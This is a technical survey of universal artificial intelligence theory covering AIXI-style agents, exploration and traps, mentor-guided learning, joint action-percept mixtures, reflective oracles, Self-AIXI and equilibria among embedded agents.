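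For the discount $1/(k(k+1))$, Lattimore and Hutter show that a deterministic policy cannot even be weakly asymptotically optimal. The agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, so exploring for one full horizon takes up a fixed share of its life so far. If it keeps exploring, its average loss does not go to zero. Cohen and colleagues suspect that strong asymptotic optimality is impossible for any agent whose horizon grows without limit, but they have no proof.

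### The price of asymptotic optimality

The two-action example shows that exploration can reduce expected reward. The two environments look identical until the agent uses B. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in the good environment must eventually use B, so it also uses B in the bad environment and receives no reward from then on. Under the initial weights, its expected long-run reward is 0.4 per step, compared with 0.5 for an agent that never explores.

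Cohen and colleagues (2020) prove a general result of this kind. They assume that no course of action in the true environment brings near-maximal value forever. Under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent for the class of all computable environments makes any given event either happen or become inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, there are no further recognizable opportunities to bring it about with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated.

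The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must carry out every computable plan infinitely often, as long as the opportunity recurs. Suppose the agent tries some plan only ten times, although the opportunity keeps coming up. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the eleventh attempt and then gives the maximum reward forever. An agent that never makes an eleventh attempt is far from optimal in that environment, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. If a plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent on each attempt, the agent has a 99% chance of being destroyed within 459 attempts.

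A similar result holds for a weakly asymptotically optimal agent if opportunities for destruction make up a positive share of all steps. These results apply to Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq.

The argument relies on the class of hypotheses being large. An agent that excludes implausible hypotheses, such as the one that the eleventh jump off a cliff leads to paradise, need not keep jumping. But it then has to know in advance which hypotheses to exclude, and universal mixtures are appealing because they presuppose very little. Being "incapacitated" in this sense may also be harmless. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a chess program is not impaired by being unable to destroy itself, but they argue that a powerful agent in the real world would have to lose much of its capacity before it became unable to destroy itself. Given the result, they consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring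 when the risk seems too great.

Many researchers avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake. Leike and colleagues show that, under such an assumption and mild conditions on the discounts, Thompson sampling's total expected loss relative to the best policy for the true environment grows more slowly than time. If some mistakes are permanent, no agent can guarantee this in every environment.

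### Learning from a mentor

An agent can also leave exploration to a mentor who knows the dangers. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which at each step either takes the action it believes is best or lets the mentor act. The more it expects to learn about the mentor or the environment from the mentor's actions, the more likely it is to defer.

If the horizon is bounded, the prior has finite entropy, and the true environment and the mentor's true policy both have positive weight, then the probability that Mentee defers goes to zero, and its value eventually at least matches the value of following the mentor from the same history. This is because Mentee's forecasts converge for both its own policy and the mentor's, so if the mentor's policy were clearly better, Mentee would predict this and switch to it.

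Mentee may never learn the consequences of actions that neither it nor the mentor takes. The table compares the agents in the original two-action example.

| Agent | First use of B | Long-run reward, good environment | Long-run reward, bad environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Never | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Optimistic | At the first step | 1 | 0 |
| Thompson sampling | After 2.5 draws on average | 1 | 0 |
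| Inq with $\eta = 1$ | At the first step with probability at least 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentee, with a mentor who knows the environment | When it first defers, if the environment is good | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mentee, with a mentor who always plays A | Never | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A well-informed mentor gives Mentee the best result in both environments. A timid mentor leaves it where the Bayes-optimal agent was.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid where each cell was a trap with probability 0.2. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself, and it deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The other exploring agents kept exploring until they fell into traps.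 The test favored Mentee because its mentor already knew where the traps were, while the other agents had to find them by trial and error.

Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and the actions Mentee chooses for itself lack even that protection. Suppose that the weights in the two-action example are reversed, with 0.6 on the good environment, and that the true environment is the bad one. The mentor knows this and always plays A. Mentee updates its beliefs about the environment only on percepts, so it learns nothing about B from the mentor's avoidance of it. The first time Mentee acts for itself, it plays B, because B has an expected value of 0.6. It then receives no reward ever again. The guarantee still holds, because the mentor would also receive no reward from then on.

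## Predicting actions and observations with one mixture

All the agents so far predict their percepts and treat their own actions as inputs. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare such an agent to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons. But a real agent runs on hardware that is part of the world it predicts, so the laws that produce its percepts also produce its actions. The obvious response is to apply Solomonoff's mixture $M$ to the whole history, including actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that AI agents based on foundation models also predict actions and percepts jointly. Researchers had usually assumed that this approach fails for AIXI, but Wyeth and Hutter found no detailed analysis of it.

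### How an action changes the weights

In a joint mixture, each hypothesis $\nu_i$ is a distribution over whole histories, so it gives probabilities to the agent's actions as well as to its percepts. After the history $h$ and the action $a$, the forecast for the next percept is

$$M(e \mid ha) = \sum_i w_i(ha)\,\nu_i(e \mid ha), \qquad w_i(ha) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{M(ha)}.$$

When the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$, its weight on each hypothesis $\nu_i$ is multiplied by $\nu_i(a \mid h)/M(a \mid h)$, so the weight rises if $\nu_i$ gave the action a higher probability than the mixture $M$ did. In a chronological mixture, the weights change only when a percept arrives. The formula for the weights in Wyeth and Hutter's paper omits the prior weight $w_i$, which is needed for the weights to add up to 1, though the line before it includes the factor.

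Suppose two hypotheses have equal weights. Under the generous hypothesis, the agent pulls a lever with probability 0.9 and it pays out with probability 2/3. Under the stingy hypothesis, the agent pulls the lever with probability 0.1 and it pays out with probability 1/3. A chronological mixture of the two environments assigns probability 0.5 to a payout after a pull. In the joint mixture, the pull changes the weights to 0.9 and 0.1, so the probability of a payout is 0.63.

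An agent that plans with the joint mixture's forecasts therefore treats its choice as evidence about the world. This is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory considers only what the action brings about. Wyeth and Hutter call the optimal planner for the joint mixture's forecasts joint AIXI. For example, an agent that compares only the next rewards might choose between the lever and a certain reward of 0.55. It pulls the lever if it uses the joint mixture and takes the certain reward if it uses the chronological one.

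This can go badly wrong if the lever is stingy. Each pull multiplies the odds of the generous hypothesis by 9. A payout then doubles the odds and a missing payout halves them, so they grow by a factor of at least 4.5 per pull. The agent therefore pulls forever and becomes certain that the lever pays two thirds of the time, when it actually pays one third of the time.

Neither hypothesis describes an agent that often pulls a stingy lever. We can add two hypotheses that swap the pairings, giving the original pairings a weight of 0.4 each and the new ones 0.1 each. The first pull then raises the probability of a generous lever to 0.74, and pulls alone can never raise it above 0.8. The payouts eventually show whether the lever is generous. If all four weights are equal, pulls provide no evidence about the lever.

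Wyeth and Hutter show that this holds generally. If every hypothesis combines a policy with an environment, and its weight is the product of a policy weight and an environment weight, the joint mixture makes the same percept forecasts as a chronological one. Solomonoff's mixture does not have such weights, because a policy and an environment with a common structure can be described more briefly together than separately. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a universal prior of this kind always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment.

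### Why the merging theorems lapse

A chronological mixture, combined with the agent's policy, dominates the true process however hard the policy is to compute. The joint mixture has to provide the action probabilities itself. It dominates $\mu^\pi$ if $\mu^\pi$ belongs to its class, which is the case when a program can compute the probabilities of both the environment and the policy. The usual theorems then apply, even if the policy chooses actions by tossing a coin.

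They do not apply to joint AIXI, because its actions are harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) informally describes this as AIXI being too smart for AIXI to understand. AIXI has to compare the values of different actions, and those values depend on forecasts that programs can compute only in the limit. Wyeth and Hutter note that choosing AIXI's exact actions may require a device that decides whether programs halt even when those programs can consult a simpler halting device. The mixture therefore gives no positive weight to the true distribution over histories.

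The environment may still be very simple. If each action and each percept is a single bit, the actions occupy the odd positions of the history and the percepts the even ones. We might hope that $M$ learns a simple rule for the even positions whatever bits appear at the odd ones.

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, studied this problem for a different reason. They considered a program that receives images of characters and has to name each one. The order of the images may follow no computable distribution, although a simple rule connects each image with its name. Hutter had asked whether $M$ learns such rules, and experts had failed to answer the question for six years.

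### The copying environment

Wyeth and Hutter translate the answer into the language of agents with the simplest possible environment. Each action is 0 or 1, and the environment returns it as a reward:

$$\mu(e \mid ha) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } e = a, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A history might begin 11 00 00 11, where the second symbol of each pair repeats the first. Lattimore and colleagues remark that any child would soon notice this pattern, but they construct a sequence of this kind on which the probability $M$ assigns to the correct second symbol does not converge to 1.

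The proof starts with strings after which $M$ expects almost nothing to follow. Fix a number $n$, begin with the empty string, and run a program that approximates $M$ from below. Whenever it finds that one of the two possible next symbols leads to a string with probability above $2^{-n}$, append the other symbol. Each such step abandons more than $2^{-n}$ of probability, so there are fewer than $2^n$ steps. The final string $z$ satisfies

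$$M(z0) + M(z1) \le 2^{1-n}.$$

But $z$ itself is fairly probable. A program that contains $n$ can carry out this procedure, write $z$ and then output nothing more, so $M(z)$ is at least a constant times $2^{-K(n)}$. Since $K(n)$ is at most about $2\log_2 n$, the share of $M(z)$ that goes to any continuation of $z$ is at most on the order of $n^2 2^{1-n}$. For $n = 20$ this is about 0.0008, ignoring the constant factor.

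Lattimore and colleagues join infinitely many such strings, choosing each to be extreme enough to outweigh the effect of those before it. Along the resulting sequence $\omega$, the probability that $M$ gives to any continuation repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero.

The last step writes every symbol of $\omega$ twice. Suppose a program writes $\omega$ up to some symbol and then outputs nothing more. By adding a fixed number of bits, we can turn it into a program that writes the doubled sequence up to the first copy of that symbol and then outputs nothing more. At infinitely many symbols, $M$ therefore leaves at least a fixed share of its probability unassigned between the two copies, so the agent's action becomes evidence that no further percept will arrive.

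There is a constant $c > 0$ such that $M$ gives the correct percept probability at least $c$ after every history in which the percepts have copied the actions, whichever action comes next, so its probability for the wrong percept cannot approach 1. This bound holds because $M$ dominates a machine that runs any program it is given, keeps only the odd symbols of the output and writes each of them twice.

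### The failure of dominance

Multiplying the forecasts for the percepts gives the environment that joint AIXI believes in:

$$M(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} M(e_k \mid h_{k-1} a_k).$$

On this sequence, infinitely many factors lie below some fixed number less than 1, so the product goes to zero. The chronological mixture gives the copying environment a positive weight $w$, so the probability it assigns to these percepts never falls below $w$. Therefore the joint mixture's percept forecasts do not dominate the chronological mixture, and the joint mixture's total loss on the percepts is infinite. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that dominance also fails in the other direction, since treating actions as evidence should sometimes improve forecasts.

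One can see what is missing from $M$'s class. Consider the hypothesis $R$ that predicts actions exactly as $M$ does and percepts by the copying rule. If $R$ had a positive weight $w$ in the mixture, then $M(h) \ge w\,R(h)$ for every history. The action probabilities on both sides would cancel, which would leave

$$M(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) \ge w\,\mu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}).$$

This is false, so $R$ is not in the class. Like $M$'s other forecasts, its action probabilities can be computed only in the limit, not from below.

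Chiang and Wyeth, in *sleeping experts in the reflective solomonoff prior*, relate this to "sleeping experts", predictors that forecast only at certain times. An environment is an expert that sleeps whenever the agent acts. They argue that $M$ can make only limited use of such experts, because each of its hypotheses must cover the whole history. A class built from rules for the next symbol can combine experts freely. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) construct such a class with reflective oracles in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

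### What normalization repairs

Normalizing $M$ removes the missing probability and so prevents this failure. Lattimore and colleagues consider computable rules that predict the next symbol after some histories and abstain after others. If such a rule makes infinitely many predictions on a given sequence and is always right, the probability that $M_{\text{norm}}$ gives to the predicted symbols converges to 1, even if the other symbols are arbitrary.

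The proof compares the right symbol with the wrong one. Let $m(x)$ be the weight of all programs that write exactly the string $x$ and halt, which is $2^{-K(x)}$ up to a constant factor. Suppose a program obeys the rule throughout the history $ha$ and then writes the wrong percept $\bar e$ instead of the right percept $e$. A machine can run the program, check each symbol against the rule and halt at the first violation. All programs that first go wrong at this point thus become programs for one finite string, and for some constant $C$

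$$M(ha\bar e) \le C\,m(ha\bar e).$$

Changing the last symbol of a string changes $K$ by at most a constant, so $m(ha\bar e)$ and $m(hae)$ are also equal up to a constant factor. An unpublished result by Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky completes the argument: along every infinite sequence, the ratio of $m$ to $M$ goes to zero. The wrong symbol's probability therefore becomes negligible compared with the right one's. (The printed proof ends with a limit of 1 for the wrong symbol, but the argument gives 0.)

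Even without normalization, the wrong symbol's probability goes to zero. Only the missing probability keeps $M$'s forecast for the right symbol away from 1. Lattimore and colleagues call the result unexpected because other convergence theorems for $M$ do not depend on normalization.

Wyeth and Hutter apply the theorem to any deterministic environment in the chronological class that keeps producing percepts. A program can find the next percept in such an environment by approximating the probabilities from below until one of them exceeds 1/2. For every infinite sequence of actions,

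$$M_{\text{norm}}(e_t \mid h_{t-1} a_t) \to 1.$$

The result has no exceptional set of probability zero, and it holds even if an adversary chooses the actions. The environment may even produce no observation after actions the agent does not take, because a second theorem by Lattimore and colleagues requires the rule to give an output only along the actual sequence.

They suspect that the theorem fails for rules that may run forever instead of abstaining. Suppose the $i$-th selected symbol is 1 if the $i$-th program halts and 0 otherwise. A rule that runs the $i$-th program and predicts 1 once it halts is never wrong, but no program can determine for which $i$ the rule will run forever.

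### Would the agent choose the bad actions?

The action sequences that cause the failure are adversarial. A computable policy, even one that tosses a coin for each action, generates them with probability zero, because $M$ dominates the true distribution over histories when the policy is computable. This argument does not cover joint AIXI, whose policy is not computable. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence, and whether it behaves well in reasonable environments.

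In the copying environment, the two parts of the selected-bits proof together show that an agent that looks only at the next reward chooses 0 only finitely often. After action 1, $M$ always assigns probability at least $c$ to a reward of 1. If the agent chose 0 infinitely often, the probability $M$ assigns to a reward of 1 after action 0 would go to zero on those occasions and eventually fall below $c$, so the agent would prefer 1. The history therefore consists only of ones from some time on, which makes it computable, and $M$ learns to predict it even without normalization. The argument does not extend to an agent that plans further ahead, because such an agent may choose 0 for the sake of later rewards.

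Convergence in random environments is an open question, even with normalization. The proof depends on wrong percepts being recognizable when they appear, but if a lever pays out with probability 2/3, neither outcome is ever wrong. Lattimore and colleagues expect that a proof would need a different approach, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to random environments. For a chronological mixture, however, the expected total loss on the percepts is at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ for every policy, in both random and deterministic environments.

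### Longer plans

The predictions converge for the next percept, and so also for any fixed number of steps ahead along the actions the agent actually takes. Convergence over the whole future would also require the errors to have a finite sum, and the theorem gives no rate of convergence. Lattimore and colleagues ask whether this sum is at most a constant times the length of the shortest program for the rule. Until someone proves such a bound, an agent whose horizon grows with its age has no guarantee that its predictions converge over that horizon, even for its own actions in a deterministic environment.

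The theorem also doesn't cover actions that the agent does not take. In a deterministic environment, a chronological mixture gives the correct percepts for any untried plan a probability of at least $w_\mu$, however long the plan. The joint mixture has a weaker guarantee, which comes from a machine that keeps the actions in any program's output and fills in the correct percepts. This machine ensures that the correct percept has a probability of at least $c$ at each step, which guarantees only $c^m$ for a plan of $m$ steps. If $w_\mu$ and $c$ are both 0.01, the guaranteed probability for a five-step plan is 0.01 for the chronological mixture and $10^{-10}$ for the joint mixture. The actual forecast may be much better. But for $M$ without normalization, no positive lower bound holds for plans of every length, because the product of the step probabilities goes to zero on the failing sequence.

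Wyeth and Hutter point out that Joint AIXI's planning is also short-sighted, because its prediction of the next percept takes account of actions up to now but not those it plans to take later. Suppose two equally probable hypotheses assign the same probability to the agent's first action, but the first hypothesis gives a reward of 1 after it and the second gives 0. Suppose also that the agent's planned second action has probability 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under the second. If the agent conditioned on this planned action, it would assign probability 0.9 to receiving the first reward, but Joint AIXI assigns it 0.5. Hutter's 2005 book contains a mixture that can be read as an attempt to condition on planned actions, but Wyeth and Hutter report an unpublished result that it is not a proper chronological semimeasure.

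Wyeth considers it more natural for an agent that predicts its own actions to choose only the next one and treat all later ones as uncertain. Such an agent has to predict its later actions well to estimate the value of the present one. The selected-bits theorem does not help with this, because it allows arbitrary symbols at the action positions.

### Actions as interventions

Pedro Ortega has long argued that an agent should never treat its own actions as evidence. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, illustrate this with a statistician who observes one value of a time series, updates her model and uses it to simulate the next value. She would not update on the simulated value, because it only reflects what she already believes. If the source of the data then produces a third value that depends on the simulated one, she should update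 on the third value, given the second, but still not on the second itself.

Their rule therefore leaves the action probabilities out of the weights:

$$v_i(h_t) \propto w_i \prod_{k=1}^{t} \nu_i(e_k \mid h_{k-1} a_k).$$

In causal inference terms, an action is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside instead of observing it. In the lever example, only payouts now change the weights, so the agent's own choices cannot lead it to believe that a stingy lever is generous.

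*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) gives a further argument. Two programs may predict the same percepts after every action but give the actions different probabilities. Suppose one gives action A probability 0.9, the other gives it 0.1, and the agent draws its actions from an equal mixture of the two. If the agent draws A first and counts it as evidence, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and it draws A again with probability 0.82. In the long run, it becomes certain of one of the programs, each equally likely to be the one, although it has learned nothing about the world.

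The intervention rule also avoids the failure in the copying environment. The copying hypothesis gives every percept probability 1, so its weight never falls, whatever the agent does, and the total loss on the percepts stays below $\ln(1/w)$. Wyeth and Hutter mention a mixture of all the hypotheses in $M$, with weights of the same form, and show that it dominates both the chronological mixture and the joint mixture's percept forecasts. They describe it as giving some weight to both causal and evidential decision theory, but evaluating them by causal standards. Ortega uses a somewhat smaller class, in which programs can approximate each next-symbol probability from below.

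Ortega and Braun acknowledge that almost all methods in adaptive control treat actions as ordinary conditions, and that this causes no problems. If an agent settles on its policy before the interaction starts, it has no uncertainty about its actions and cannot learn anything from them. The distinction matters only if the agent is uncertain about its own policy, as joint AIXI is.

Ortega and Braun's agent chooses actions by a form of Thompson sampling, drawing a new hypothesis at every step, which can make it very slow to learn. Suppose a reward requires taking action A $k$ times in a row in one environment and action B $k$ times in a row in another. A Bayes-optimal agent finds out which environment it is in after $k$ steps. Ortega and Braun's agent switches between A and B at random and needs about $2^k$ steps, or about a million for $k = 20$. The sampling causes this delay, not the weights,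 since AIXI also updates only on percepts but plans ahead.

Under the rule, an agent can still learn by watching others. In Ortega's later paper, an action that the world writes, such as a demonstration, counts as an observation. If a coin toss that the agent cannot foresee decides whether the agent or the world fills each slot in a text, the expected total KL divergence between what the world would have written and the agent's own choices is at most $r\ln(1/w)$, where $r$ is the largest odds that a slot falls to the agent. With $w = 2^{-100}$, the bound is 69 nats if the agent fills half the slots and 624 if it fills nine out of ten. The toss must be unforeseeable because an agent that can tell demonstrations from its own turns may learn what happens in demonstrations without learning to do the same itself.

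### Actions as evidence

The best argument for the other side involves agents that resemble each other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* considers an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Suppose both players receive 0.7 if they both cooperate and 0.3 if they both defect, and if only one defects, that player receives 1 and the other receives nothing. If the agent treats its choice as independent of its copy's, it expects 0.3 more from defecting, whatever the copy does. But the copy will make the same choice as the agent, so the agent gets 0.7 by cooperating and 0.3 by defecting. If the other player is not an exact copy but makes the same choice with probability $s$, cooperating has the higher expected reward when $s$ exceeds 5/7.

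The paper argues that such similarities are common, because AI systems may derive from the same base model and different agents may find the same solution to a problem. A joint mixture accounts for them automatically, since one program for two similar agents is shorter than two separate programs.

The two approaches disagree less in repeated play. If an agent sees its copy's move after each of its own moves, it is in the copying environment, which belongs to the chronological class. The copy's move is a percept, so it also counts as evidence under Ortega's rule. If the agent cooperates once and sees its copy do the same, it can rule out the hypothesis that the copy always defects. The approaches differ mainly when no percept has yet revealed the connection between the agent's move and its copy's, as in a single game.

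A prior correlation between actions and outcomes can mislead an agent in exactly these cases. If most people who pull a lever have seen it pay out, then watching a stranger pull it is good evidence that it pays out often, but the agent's own decision to pull it without having seen anything is not. Ortega describes confusing the two as the characteristic error of learning from other people's behaviour, which reflects information that the learner lacks. A joint mixture can avoid this error only if its hypotheses distinguish the agent's own reasons for acting from those of others.

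An agent may also need to learn that something else can change its actions. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its actions instead of predicting them, so it would keep entering these rooms, intending to behave properly each time. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn how it usually behaves there. Under Ortega's rule, the robot could learn this too if it recorded the corrupted actions as observations, but it would have to know which actions the radiation had changed.

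## Agents whose own behaviour lies inside their hypothesis class

Joint AIXI loses its merging guarantee because no program in its hypothesis class can compute its actions. Game theorists met the same difficulty in the 1990s with players who learn about each other, since each player's hypotheses have to include opponents who are also learning. Reflective oracles make it possible to build a class that contains the agents that reason about it. Merging then applies to the whole history, including actions. But these agents may still be wrong about actions they never take, and some may also be wrong about what they would do next.

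### The grain of truth in repeated games

Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 theorem is about players who repeat a game forever, know their own payoffs and see every move. Each player has a belief about the others' strategies and plays a best response to it. Suppose every belief contains a grain of truth, meaning it puts positive weight on the strategies the others actually use. Then for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a time after which, with probability above $1 - \varepsilon$, all players' forecasts of the rest of the game are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth in total variation distance. From then on, play is close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium.

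Suppose, for example, that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points per round and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Let $g_t$ be the strategy that cooperates until round $t$ or until either player has defected, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. The strategy $g_\infty$ defects only after the other player has. A best response to any mixture of these strategies is again one of them, because the only choice is when to defect first.

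Suppose both players give $g_\infty$ a weight of 1/2 and $g_0, g_1, g_2, \ldots$ weights of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, and use a discount factor of 0.9. At the start, $g_\infty$ has an expected value of 1.5 points per round, while immediate defection has 1.15. Both players therefore follow $g_\infty$, which is among the strategies both consider possible. After ten rounds of cooperation, each gives it a weight of 0.999.

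This works because the class is narrow. If the players also considered tit for tat, which repeats the opponent's last move, a best response might return to cooperation after a defection, and no $g_t$ does that. Adding the new best response to the class changes the other player's belief, and with it the other player's best response, which may again lie outside the class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes this circularity as the core of the grain-of-truth problem. A solution needs a class that already contains the best responses to beliefs over it.

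John Nachbar argued in 1997 that such classes are hard to find. He showed that in many repeated games, players cannot learn to predict every strategy in a suitably varied class while also having their own best responses inside it. Matching pennies shows a simplified version of the main idea. Ann and Ben each choose heads or tails, and Ann wins if the choices match. Suppose Ann's best response to her belief about Ben is deterministic. Ben could then use a nemesis, a strategy that computes Ann's next move and plays the opposite.

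If Ann gives the nemesis positive weight and faces it, her forecasts merge with its play. She soon expects to lose every remaining round, yet she is also almost certain of the nemesis's next move and could win that round by matching it. Her strategy is therefore not a best response to her belief. For it to be one, her belief must exclude the nemesis. But if a program can compute Ann's strategy, a program can also compute the nemesis, so a belief that includes all computable strategies has no computable deterministic best response. If Ann holds such a belief and plays a deterministic best response, and Ben's belief covers only computable strategies, then his belief cannot include hers.

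In 2022, Thomas Norman defended the possibility of Bayesian learning in repeated games against this objection. Reflective oracles offer a different way to avoid the objection, in which players randomize whenever a definite answer would contradict itself.

### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this machine outputs 1 on this input greater than $p$?", where the machine may query the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below $p$. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

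The oracle's random answers prevent paradoxes. For example, suppose a machine queries the oracle on whether the machine's own probability of outputting 1 exceeds 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the probability would be 0, and if it always answered no, the probability would be 1, so both answers would be wrong. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes or no with equal probability. The machine then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, for which a random answer is allowed.

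Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that an oracle can answer all such questions consistently. The oracle also handles machines that may never finish. If a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle treats the probability of 1 as some fixed number between 0.3 and 0.5. Every machine therefore yields a full probability measure.

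Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Their class contains all computable policies and, for every prior over it that a program can approximate from below, a Bayes-optimal policy. To choose between actions $a$ and $b$ with values between 0 and 1, the agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac12 + \frac{\text{value of } a - \text{value of } b}{2}$$

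and asks the oracle whether this exceeds 1/2. It takes $a$ if the answer is yes and $b$ otherwise. If the values are equal, the oracle may choose at random. The agent's policy is then the behaviour of a machine with access to the oracle, so it belongs to the class.

In matching pennies, the nemesis now has to ask the oracle whether Ann is more likely to play heads. Suppose Ann cares only about the current round and is nearly certain that she faces the nemesis. If the oracle were sure to say yes, the nemesis would play tails. Ann would foresee this and play tails too, so the answer would be wrong. A definite no fails in the same way. Ann must therefore play heads with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle's answers must be close to even so that she has no reason to prefer either side. Both players then choose heads about half the time, as in the game's Nash equilibrium.

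The oracle is not computable, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein show that one version is computable in the limit. They also show that a grain of truth is not enough for players to reach a Nash equilibrium if they do not know their environment, because Bayes-optimal agents may explore too little. Agents that use Thompson sampling converge to approximate Nash equilibria in every computable multi-agent environment.

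For an agent that predicts its own actions, the hypotheses are distributions over whole histories, each generated by a machine with the oracle. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) combine these hypotheses into a universal mixture that a machine with the oracle can compute. If such a machine can also generate the environment's percepts, the true distribution $\mu^\pi$ is in the class, even when the policy $\pi$ plans with the mixture. The mixture then dominates $\mu^\pi$, so by the Blackwell-Dubins theorem its predictions of the joint future of actions and percepts merge fully with those of $\mu^\pi$.

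The oracle handles unfinished computations in an arbitrary way that affects the forecasts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* therefore proposes a different oracle, which answers questions only about the universal mixture itself, such as whether it gives the next bit a probability above $p$. Computations that never finish add nothing to this mixture, so it is closer to Solomonoff's. Merging extends to this mixture through the end symbol described earlier. However, all agents that use the oracle must share one prior. Before writing each bit, a machine must also fix a limit on its questions to the oracle, which rules out exact planning over an infinite future. It is unknown whether more than one such oracle exists for a given prior.

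### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines Self-AIXI, an agent that replaces most of AIXI's planning with prediction. Self-AIXI has a mixture $\xi$ over environments and a separate mixture $\zeta$ over policies, one of which may be its own. Percepts change only the environment weights, and actions change only the policy weights.

Self-AIXI evaluates an action on the assumption that its later actions will follow $\zeta$. With geometric discounting, it chooses the action $a$ that maximizes

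$$Q(h, a) = \sum_e \xi(e \mid ha)\,\bigl((1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma V_\xi^\zeta(hae)\bigr).$$

This improves on the predicted behaviour by only one step, but the improvements build on each other. Once $\zeta$ has learned that the agent makes one-step improvements, its predictions of later actions include them. Another one-step improvement then amounts to planning two steps ahead, and so on.

The main theorem shows that the expected difference between Self-AIXI's value and the optimal value, both according to $\xi$, goes to zero on the histories that Self-AIXI produces. This requires that Self-AIXI's own policy have positive weight in $\zeta$, so that $\zeta$ learns to predict it. Catt and colleagues give no class with this property, but reflective oracles provide one. The theorem also needs an assumption, discussed below, about actions that Self-AIXI does not take.

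The proof that Self-AIXI collects as much reward as AIXI in the true environment also assumes that, along Self-AIXI's history, $\xi$ comes to predict correctly what would happen if AIXI's policy took over from there. This again requires correct off-policy predictions, which merging along Self-AIXI's own history does not provide.

The approach may have practical advantages, since an agent with a good predictor need not plan from scratch after every percept. In experiments, a small approximation of Self-AIXI did better than a small approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

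### Embedded agents and their equilibria

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives its embedded agents a single mixture $\rho$ over whole histories, so an agent's action can change its beliefs about the environment. The paper calls each hypothesis a universe because it describes both the agent and its environment. One version plans over the infinite future with the forecasts $\rho(e \mid ha)$ and ignores $\rho$'s predictions of its own actions. Another plans $k$ steps ahead and assumes that its later actions will follow $\rho$. With $k = 1$, this is Self-AIXI's rule applied to one joint mixture.

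Similar agents have a shorter joint description, which lowers the bound on the total loss. For two copies of a 100-bit program, the bound is about 69 nats (ignoring the rest of the description), compared with 139 nats for separate priors over policies and environments. The paper notes that these are only upper bounds and that the actual losses may be the same.

The best-response version converges to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, which is a subjective equilibrium where an agent's action may also count as evidence about another agent's simultaneous move. The theorem requires a grain of truth and positive probability for every finite history.

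In the paper's main example, two identical agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with the points given above, and each cares only about the current round. Each gives probability $\alpha$ to the hypothesis that the other is an exact copy, and $1 - \alpha$ to the hypothesis that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy defects in the first $k$ rounds if the other player does too. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the odds that the other agent is a copy are

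$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)\,m_k},$$

because under the copy hypothesis only one policy has to have defected by chance. With these payoffs, cooperation is the better choice once the odds exceed 1.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.3$ and $m_k = 0.2 + 0.8 \times 2^{-k}$. The odds are 0.43 at the start, 0.71 after one round and 1.07 after two, so both agents defect twice and then cooperate forever. If $\alpha$ is at most 1/6, the odds never exceed 1 and they defect forever. Both outcomes are subjective embedded equilibria in the limit, and which one the agents reach depends on the prior. The paper argues that Occam's razor favours a large $\alpha$, since one policy is shorter to describe than two.

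Two agents might hold different beliefs about what would follow a deviation, but in an embedded equilibrium all agents evaluate deviations with the same distribution, which specifies how their policies depend on each other. Mutual cooperation between copies is an embedded equilibrium if they always choose the same action under this distribution, although it is not a Nash equilibrium of the game played once. In repeated games, if all agents use the same mixture, their play approaches that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

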